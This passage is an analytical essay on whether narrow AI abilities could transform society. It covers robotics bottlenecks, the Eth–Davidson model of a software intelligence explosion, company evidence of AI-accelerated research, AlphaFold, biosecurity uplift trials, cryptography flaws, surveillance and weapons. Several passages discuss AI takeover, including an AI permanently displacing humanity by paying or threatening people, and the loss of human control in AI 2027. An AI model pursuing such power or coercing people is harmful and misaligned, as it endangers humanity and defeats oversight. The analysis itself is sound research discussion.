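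The trial also covered a single task. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited a few weeks of further training with a marked improvement and said performance fell only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is quick for one task, but it would be a long wait if every new job in the factory needed the same training.

Results on other tasks vary widely. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup and set it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The comparison model never managed the lid or the dustpan. An earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time, according to company charts cited in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates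 Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Progress is fast, but success at one task is a poor guide to success at another, even when the two look similar to a person.

Developers can also adapt general-purpose models to control robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking models trained on text and images from the web and training them further on records of a robot's movements. The robot could then follow some instructions and handle some objects that those records didn't include. This is some evidence that the same kind of model that writes code and proves theorems could also be a basis for physical skills. But the web training didn't teach the robot any new movements, so somebody still had to collect examples of each physical skill.

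Businesses' plans for humanoid robots are modest. The logistics company GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If transformation requires machines that can do most manual work, it is probably not imminent. In computer-based work, too, the best models still fall short of professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test made from paid freelance jobs.

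### Working around the bottleneck

A firm with one slow step has a strong reason to get rid of it. Many warehouses use simple wheeled machines to carry shelves to workers, which removes most of the walking without a robot that can do the worker's job. Similarly, a dishwasher cleans plates without using a sponge. In the formula, *s* describes the old way of working, so a firm can raise *s* by redesigning its work, even if AI does not improve. Critics of the breadth requirement can also point to Potlogea and Ho, who found that bottlenecks slowed growth in their model much less than they had expected.

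Defenders of this view can reply that researchers have always been able to redesign their work, yet bottlenecks have persisted. Erdil and Barnett note that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research, with only marginal effects on the pace of science. If researchers could easily avoid the remaining steps, progress should have sped up more. Some steps are also very hard to redesign, such as a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, which takes five years to run. And as the automated steps become cheap, the slow ones take up a growing share of the cost, which economists call the Baumol effect.

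The evidence from earlier research tools is weaker than it looks, because those tools sped up some of a researcher's tasks and left the rest to the researcher. AI that takes over entire projects would give laboratories much more reason to reorganize. How quickly they and other organizations would reorganize is a separate question about adoption.

AI might also remove the bottleneck by automating robotics research. METR raises the possibility that this could lead to machines that do virtually all physical tasks. The AI that started the process could then be quite narrow, with broad capabilities developing later as a result. Erdil and Barnett's reasoning suggests that this would be slow, because better robots require experiments with real hardware, and large numbers of robots require mines, factories and power plants. The disagreement is about timing, and both sides could accept that an economy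 growing at 20% a year for decades would eventually need machines that can do manual work.

### Harm needs less breadth

The bottleneck argument applies to production, where every step has to work, but an attacker can cause serious harm with only one capability, if it is the right one. A city is in serious trouble if its electricity fails, even if its offices, roads and hospitals are intact. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control among the severe risks of AGI, and adds that less advanced systems could also pose them "to lesser degrees".

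This qualification matters because causing harm also has bottlenecks. Someone with a written plan for a pathogen still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. METR suggests that for influence campaigns, reaching an audience may be a greater obstacle than producing the content. If so, an AI that writes propaganda a thousand times faster might change little. But an attacker doesn't need AI to supply the missing steps. A state with trained biologists and laboratories might lack only one piece of knowledge, which a narrow system could provide.

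Karnofsky's definition includes changes for the worse, and a catastrophe that destroyed most of civilization would be large enough to qualify. A defender of the breadth requirement would therefore need a different definition to argue that such harm is not a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. The requirement is much more convincing for sustained economic growth than for transformation in general.

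The view may also hold for one kind of harm, the permanent displacement of humanity. An AI that did this would have to keep its own power stations and chip factories running, which takes a great deal of physical work. It wouldn't strictly need robots at first, though, because an AI that could pay or threaten people could get them to do the work.

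## The view that automating AI research would be enough

An AI that could do only one job might still transform society if that job were AI research. Even if it couldn't nurse patients, wire houses or run a chemistry laboratory, it could design the systems that later did. People who hold this view can accept most of the case for broad ability, but they think humans only have to build the first system because AI can build the later ones.

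The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" of this kind in 1965. Skeptics often reply that better AI needs better chips, and that nobody can build a chip factory in a few weeks. Eth and Davidson (2025) address this objection in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by asking what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. They imagine an AI that can do all the work of the remote research staff at a leading AI company. It improves only software, which here means everything except the chips, including the architecture, the training method, the data and the tools around the model.

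A company that built such an AI could immediately run many copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, and the training chips could be switched to running the finished model. By 2025 that would already have meant hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected many millions within a few years. They guess that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two. But the first copies might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

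### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Suppose one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in its first two papers halve the computing power that a researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. The next halving is harder because the easy ideas are gone. If it takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. But progress is slowing down if it takes six papers, because the two researchers then need three months.

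Eth and Davidson capture the difference in a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever put into the field. Software has doubled in quality when the same chips can do twice as much useful research. If *S* is software quality and *E* is cumulative effort, then:

S ∝ E^r

To double *S*, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. When people do the research, that is all there is to it. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of *S* also doubles the workforce, which then gets through the work twice as fast. Therefore:

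time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, with equal doubling times. If the first doubling takes a month, the formula gives:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Software quality after six months |
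|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 7 times the starting level |
| 0.7 | Takes 35% longer | 14 times |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 64 times |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | About 590 times |
| 3 | Takes 37% less time | Infinite after 2.7 months |

The infinity, which arrives after about nine months at *r* = 1.2, is a product of the mathematics. In reality there must be some best possible software for a given set of chips, and *r* has to fall toward zero as researchers approach it. Eth and Davidson think that limit is a long way off. A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, and by 2025 developers were using close to 100 times as many to train the largest models. If machines could learn as efficiently as people, software could still improve a lot. The comparison is shaky, though, because estimates of the brain's computing power are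 uncertain and the 10^24 figure leaves out whatever evolution built in before birth.

Even a fizzle could bring dramatic progress. At *r* = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in 2025, which came from both better software and more chips. The 30-fold improvement would also start from an AI that could already do research.

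### What the estimates of *r* measure

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by dividing the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times cumulative human effort has doubled. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, Epoch AI's analysts used the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for effort. Their median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimization), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

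Eth and Davidson raised these numbers to a best guess of between 1 and 4, to allow for progress that efficiency figures miss, such as better tools around a model and abilities that earlier models lacked. The adjustments are judgments, and the underlying data are loosely related to the question. The image-recognition figure, for example, measures the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one.

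A bigger problem is that computing power was growing too. The amount used for the largest training runs rose about fourfold a year, which let researchers test more ideas, and at larger scale. If half of the measured software progress came from the extra chips, an *r* of 1.4 falls to 0.7, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. Eth and Davidson accept the point and cut their estimate to between about 0.5 and 2. At the low end, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the high end it takes 29% less time. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, the stock of chips stays fixed and society doesn't act to slow progress.

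They didn't cut the estimate further because better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so more people can run it. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But this helps only if small models remain a good guide to large ones. If a new idea works only in very large models, researchers have to test it there, and a useful experiment needs more computing power with every generation of models.

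Training time is a separate limit. The largest models take months to train, so if each generation has to wait for the previous one to finish training, even brilliant ideas won't speed up progress much. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the last, any number of generations would fit into 20 months. If each took 25% less, they would fit into eight. But developers couldn't use those same gains to improve their models. An explosion therefore requires both *r* above 1 and shrinking training runs, unless developers find ways to improve models without retraining them.

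Workers also get in each other's way. Ten people rarely do in one month what one person does in ten months, and the same is probably true of AI researchers, though they may coordinate better. This effect would bring both the explosion and the fizzle closer to steady exponential growth. Five months after Eth and Davidson's report, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* presented a fuller model that included this effect, the size of the initial speed-up, and the distance to the limits of software.

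### Before automation is complete

The calculation of *r* begins when AI can do all the research and assumes that nobody buys more chips. In practice, AI takes over research gradually while companies buy chips as fast as they can. Tom Davidson had already modeled that case in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, and how much more to train one that could do all of them. Developers close this gap through higher spending, better chips and better software. As they do, AI takes on a growing share of the research on both chips and software, which speeds up progress. Davidson gave roughly even odds that getting from 20% to all tasks would take less than three years. *GATE* later used a similar gap to model the economy.

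As long as people still do part of the research, the bottleneck formula applies to AI laboratories as it does to building a hospital. Eth and Davidson expect the staff to move to whatever AI can't yet do. Once AI handles 95% of the tasks, the remaining 5% could get 20 times as much human attention as before. The extra attention may not help if the staff aren't good at those tasks, or if the task is waiting for an experiment to finish.

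*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of the loop, is a story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that trains its models to be good at AI research above all else. In March 2027 it has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times faster than a person. Yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with human staff, because the company is short of computing power for experiments and of good judgment about which ones to run. Later models take over that judgment, and by autumn OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress every week. Almost everything else in the story, from the race with China to the possible loss of human control, follows from that jump. A reader who doubts that AI will soon be able to choose good experiments can accept the story's account of automated coding but reject the jump and its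 consequences.

### Why critics expect less

An explosion requires *r* to stay above 1 through many doublings, and a value measured over one decade doesn't guarantee that. The image-recognition estimate covers the years when deep neural networks were new to the field and easy improvements were presumably plentiful. Genewein and colleagues accept that the loop could in principle make growth rates themselves rise, but note that in finite systems something usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. They don't know when growth would slow, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. If it slowed after two doublings, the world would be much as it was, but after twenty, software would be a million times better, and the eventual slowdown would do little to reduce the impact.

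Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who studies how to evaluate AI agents, disputes a different part of the argument. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he separated AI that improves itself from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies any other. He thinks companies can achieve self-improvement in the lab. But "an AI that built its successor" might mean only that a model proposed thousands of small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, which programs have done in simpler forms for years. At the other extreme, it would mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI.

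Narayanan expects the near-term version to be closer to the first, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. Speed and efficiency are easy to check, unlike creativity. He saw nothing in language models close to the great scientific insights, which connect seemingly unrelated fields. He hypothesized that this is because models lack the compact, flexible concepts people think with.

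However, the loop may not need much creativity to start. In the example with the papers, the researchers become cheaper to run but no cleverer, and a computer can check whether running costs have fallen. Genewein and colleagues also report that past efficiency gains came mostly from many small changes that add up, rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. That makes automated trial and error look more powerful than it does in Narayanan's description, though it might still run out of ideas sooner than human researchers would.

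Events since July have weakened the point about insight. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The proof is hard to call uncreative, but a computer can check it, so the result fits Narayanan's distinction between checkable and uncheckable work.

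His other objection concerns what happens after the AI exists. New medical treatments would often still need 10 to 15 years of trials, and some problems have limits that no intelligence can overcome. Nobody will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, for example, because tiny measurement errors grow too fast. These limits don't affect *r*, so an explosion in software could be real and still take decades to change medicine. This is part of a wider thesis, which Narayanan developed with Sayash Kapoor, that technology spreads slowly. Someone who thinks automating AI research would be enough therefore has to show both that AI improves quickly and that enough of the world can change without waiting for trials, factories and laws.

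### What the AI companies have seen

The first large body of evidence, from the autumn of 2026, is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. AI was making 91.3% of code changes by September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging got through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts. Google's internal index of AI capability had kept rising steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

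The 88.1% shows that people were still part of the loop, so AI wasn't yet supplying the effort, as an explosion would require. It doesn't show how much work the people did, because three one-line instructions would have been enough to put a change in that group. The steady index is more informative. If AI was writing nearly all the code and progress was no faster, then writing code was probably not the main constraint on researchers. The problems may instead have been getting harder about as fast as the help improved, but neither explanation gives a value for *r*.

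On November 29 the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI systems were helping to design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and find errors in their successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say this process ran by itself.

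That doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If progress would have slowed without AI, then AI can be a major factor even though progress is no faster than before. The four models also struck different balances between speed and depth, so the number of releases is a poor measure of how much the technology improved. Google also has a financial reason to talk about self-improvement. According to The Next Web, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said in August that self-improvement was becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI, while admitting that current revenue couldn't justify the spending.

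The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

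The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and including other companies' models brought the figure down to 1.4. The low end of that range is hard to distinguish from Google's finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Sarma and colleagues had warned that companies might be reluctant to share such measurements, even though they consider the speed-up of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability.

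Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is a doubled pace plausibly due to AI. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the doubling several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

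A doubled pace of progress doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound, which depends on *r*. In the model, the pace of software progress equals *r* times the growth rate of cumulative effort. If AI suddenly doubles the amount of research done each month, the pace doubles at first whether *r* is 0.5 or 3. Without new chips, the pace would then start to fall as the remaining ideas got harder if *r* were below 1, but would keep rising if *r* were above 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to expect a rise. But Anthropic keeps adding chips, so even a continued rise wouldn't show that software alone could sustain it.

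There are already signs of a bottleneck. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that Anthropic employees informally said AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. If that is even roughly right, most of the gain did not carry through to finished models. By the bottleneck formula, speeding up about 55% of the work twelvefold would double the overall pace. O'Shei suspects that the other 45% or so is mainly waiting for computer time and checking results.

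### Having ideas and judging them

Owen (2024) interviewed people in the field for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they expected AI to take over engineering before it took over coming up with ideas. By 2026, AI was doing well at ideas too, at least where success was easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents at Anthropic to work on ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and flattering the user. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

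This is good evidence that AI can supply real research effort. It doesn't show how fast the returns to that effort diminish, because nobody repeated the exercise as the remaining faults got harder to fix. The agents also had a score to improve and models small enough to experiment on with little compute, and research on the largest models often has neither.

There is less evidence that models are good at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% on 19 tries out of 20, so the best result was barely distinguishable from luck. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah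 Wang described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), where two scored near chance and one scored below it.

Safety proposals may be unusually hard to judge. A model that can't tell which of two ideas is better can still try both, so a company with plenty of chips can make up for a lot of bad judgment. But in a loop with a fixed number of chips, every experiment on a bad idea displaces one on a good idea, so poor judgment would directly lower *r*.

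## The view that a few narrow abilities would be enough

Other abilities besides AI research may also matter far more than the rest. AI that was extremely good at one of them might transform society even if it were mediocre at most jobs and no help in building better AI. Candidates include codebreaking, because banks and armies depend on a small number of encryption methods; biology, because an infectious disease can spread from one city to every country; and surveillance, because a government that could identify all its opponents might never lose power. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects definitions of advanced AI, some of which already focus on particular critical capabilities instead of general ability.

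A narrow ability can come from a general system. A general-purpose chatbot that was superb at breaking codes would fit this view just as well as a program that could only break codes.

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for this view, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class them as only "narrowly transformative". A narrow ability would meet Karnofsky's higher threshold only if its effects spread well beyond its own domain.

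### What AlphaFold changed

The release of AlphaFold 2 is a good test of what a narrow ability can do for a science, because AlphaFold does only one job, which is to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs can attach to it. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Researchers had found about 130,000 distinct structures this way since the 1970s. In July 2021, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins, and its free database later grew to more than 200 million. The predictions are often about as accurate as an experiment.

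After AlphaFold, biologists kept solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. They used its predictions mainly as a starting point for interpreting their own X-ray data. By the end of 2024, more than half of new structures with no similar known structure to work from were solved with an AlphaFold template, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

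Hill and Stein also looked at research that builds on protein structures. They compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins whose structure it revealed for the first time. After the release, papers about the newly revealed proteins increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers about the others, and the gap was above 35% by 2024. Early drug experiments showed no detectable shift toward these proteins, but the data were noisy, and companies keep much of this work private.

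These percentages compare two groups of proteins, so part of the increase may come from biologists switching away from familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) likewise found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold. There is better evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study than that it made them discover more.

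*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) gives a more favorable estimate. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline group, though they published only 2.5% more papers. If AlphaFold had caused a rise of nearly half among a large share of the field, the field's total should have risen too, unless everyone else was doing less. A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that productive researchers adopted the tool sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but matching can't remove differences that the records don't show. Innovation Growth Lab, which published the evaluation, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but still describes the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as "moderate and mixed".

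AlphaFold's early influence was concentrated among computational researchers, according to experts cited in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026). By comparison, cryo-electron microscopy, which takes images of frozen proteins, changed experimental practice across structural biology.

The lack of a shift in drug research isn't very surprising. A protein's shape can help a chemist design a molecule that attaches to it, but it doesn't show whether blocking that protein would help a patient. Biologists have to work that out first, and three years may not be enough.

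### From a molecule to a medicine

Rentosertib is further along in testing. In September 2026 its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), gave the drug to the first patient in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico plans to give 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks and compare how fast the two groups lose lung capacity, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

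No AI can shorten those 52 weeks, but AI could still have a large effect by choosing better drugs. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many medicines. Rentosertib alone can't show whether this is happening, because a single drug could succeed by luck and most drugs fail anyway. Telling a 20% success rate from a 10% rate would take results from roughly a hundred AI-designed drugs.

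The most doubtful step in medicine is therefore from a well-designed molecule to a benefit in patients. Even preventing every death from cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would later die of something else. By comparison, world life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800. For medicine alone to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, AI would probably have to help defeat many diseases at once or slow aging itself.

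### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Knowledge of biology can also help someone make a weapon. For AI to cause a catastrophe this way, its advice would have to enable a person to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. That person would still have to get materials, escape notice, and produce something that spread faster than health authorities could contain it.

AI is already very good at the part done on a computer. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. The AI alone often did even better, so the novices weren't making full use of it.

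Results in a real laboratory have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks. Both groups had the internet, and their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to a group, in how to use AI. The tasks together represented the main stages of a virology project. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

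With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

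Many readers took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed that step, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the completion rate to 12 out of 29, or 41%. Lack of manual skill therefore accounted for less of the failure than it had seemed, and wrong advice from the AI accounted for some of the rest. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

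The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since those who got the planning right may also have been better at the hands-on work, and it covers only one task. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat a trial of mid-2025 models as a measurement of what AI can do now. Repeating the trial with current models could resolve much of the uncertainty.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience would hinder someone trying to misuse biology. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, which many people have or could learn. Automation might also reduce the need for skill. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents planned molecular biology experiments and ran the equipment that carried them out. But *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner,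 2026) notes that people built that laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations also involved no cells or animals.

The step from advice to finished laboratory work remains the most doubtful, and the later steps matter too. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They evidently thought other obstacles would keep much of the added success from leading to outbreaks, though a doubled risk would still be very serious.

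### Computer security

AI capabilities can take effect most directly in security, because an attack on a computer is itself software and needs no laboratory. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

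The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first, and they are keeping their methods secret. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings rattled financial markets that week.

The newer "post-quantum" standards already offer a defense. Cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch to these standards in several years, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They argue that testing models for this ability before release is good for security because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

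The argument is sound as long as defenders use the time and attackers haven't made the same discovery. Two companies made it separately, which suggests that others could too. Switching also protects only future messages. If a weakness lets someone read encrypted messages, an attacker who copied them years ago can still read them after the switch.

Attackers and defenders also raced over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On October 21, 2026, its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. Some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily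 limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By October 26, attackers had broken into vulnerable decoy servers set up by a researcher, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only five days had passed and some intruders stay hidden for months. The precautions may also explain why little happened.

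The most doubtful step is that attackers can use a flaw before defenders remove it. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable websites install a fix each day. If attackers need five days to build a working attack, only 3% of the sites are still exposed when they finish, compared with 50% if AI cuts that time to one day. Faster patching, which AI can also help with, would cancel this advantage. Software might even become safer in the long run, because a developer's fix removes the flaw from every machine that installs it, though old equipment that nobody updates would stay at risk.

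### Surveillance and political control

Spying on a whole population used to take an enormous amount of labor. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and a large network of informants for a population of around 16 million. AI can replace much of that labor.

Suppose a government wants to find 5,000 protest organizers among 50 million adults, using software that classifies 99% of people correctly. The software would identify 4,950 of the organizers but also wrongly flag about 500,000 other people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be organizers. Checking each name for half an hour would take about 250,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work for one officer. The government might not bother to check the names if it only wanted to frighten people. If it did want to check them, a language model that could read everyone's messages might do so in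 days.

The most doubtful step is from having information about people to making them obey. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, yet the regime fell in 1989. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces didn't intervene. Knowing who the marchers were wouldn't have helped unless somebody was prepared to stop them. This supports Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's judgment that politics matters more than technology here.

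But surveillance that worked early enough could prevent such a crowd from forming. If police arrested organizers before they could find one another, soldiers might never face the choice. This is harder to avoid because the same cameras and software can find kidnappers and missing children, which gives democratic governments ordinary reasons to buy them. A later government could then put them to other uses.

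### Weapons

Autonomous weapons could let a small group control a country without soldiers' cooperation, which would remove the check that mattered in Leipzig. They could also give one state such a military advantage that others had to submit or fight. But cheap autonomous drones might help a small country defend itself against a larger one, and could spare soldiers' lives.

A decisive weapon can take much more than scientific knowledge to produce. The physics behind the atomic bomb was a narrow body of knowledge, but the Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction and in running factories. Similarly, if an AI designed an excellent drone, its owner would still have to build a million of them.

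The most doubtful step is whether one side could keep its lead long enough to use it, since an enemy also has time to respond. Nuclear deterrence makes this especially difficult. Suppose AI could find each of a rival's ten missile submarines with 90% reliability. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding all ten would be only 35%, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. An attacker would need near-perfect results on the first try, against a rival that could build decoys or add submarines. Even if AI never became that reliable, it could make nuclear war more likely, because a state that feared losing its submarines might put its missiles on higher alert.

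### Specialized or general systems?

Two different kinds of AI are useful in biology. Specialized models such as AlphaFold learn from biological data and predict or design molecules. They can do things no person can, but an expert usually has to pose the problem and test the answer. General language models can explain a technique to a beginner, find the mistake in a failed experiment or plan a project.

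Specialized models matter most for people who are already skilled. In one demonstration, researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). A list of molecules is not a weapon, and the same article notes that many scientists consider present safeguards sufficient. General models matter more for people without training, which is why the trials with novices used them.

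The two kinds are now merging. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 attached to their targets as required, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). A general model can also run specialized programs as tools, so it can succeed at a task like this without having learned all the chemistry. OpenAI now sells a workbench for scientists inside ChatGPT, built on a model for biology and chemistry called GPT-Rosalind, as Torres (2026) describes in *No. 024*.

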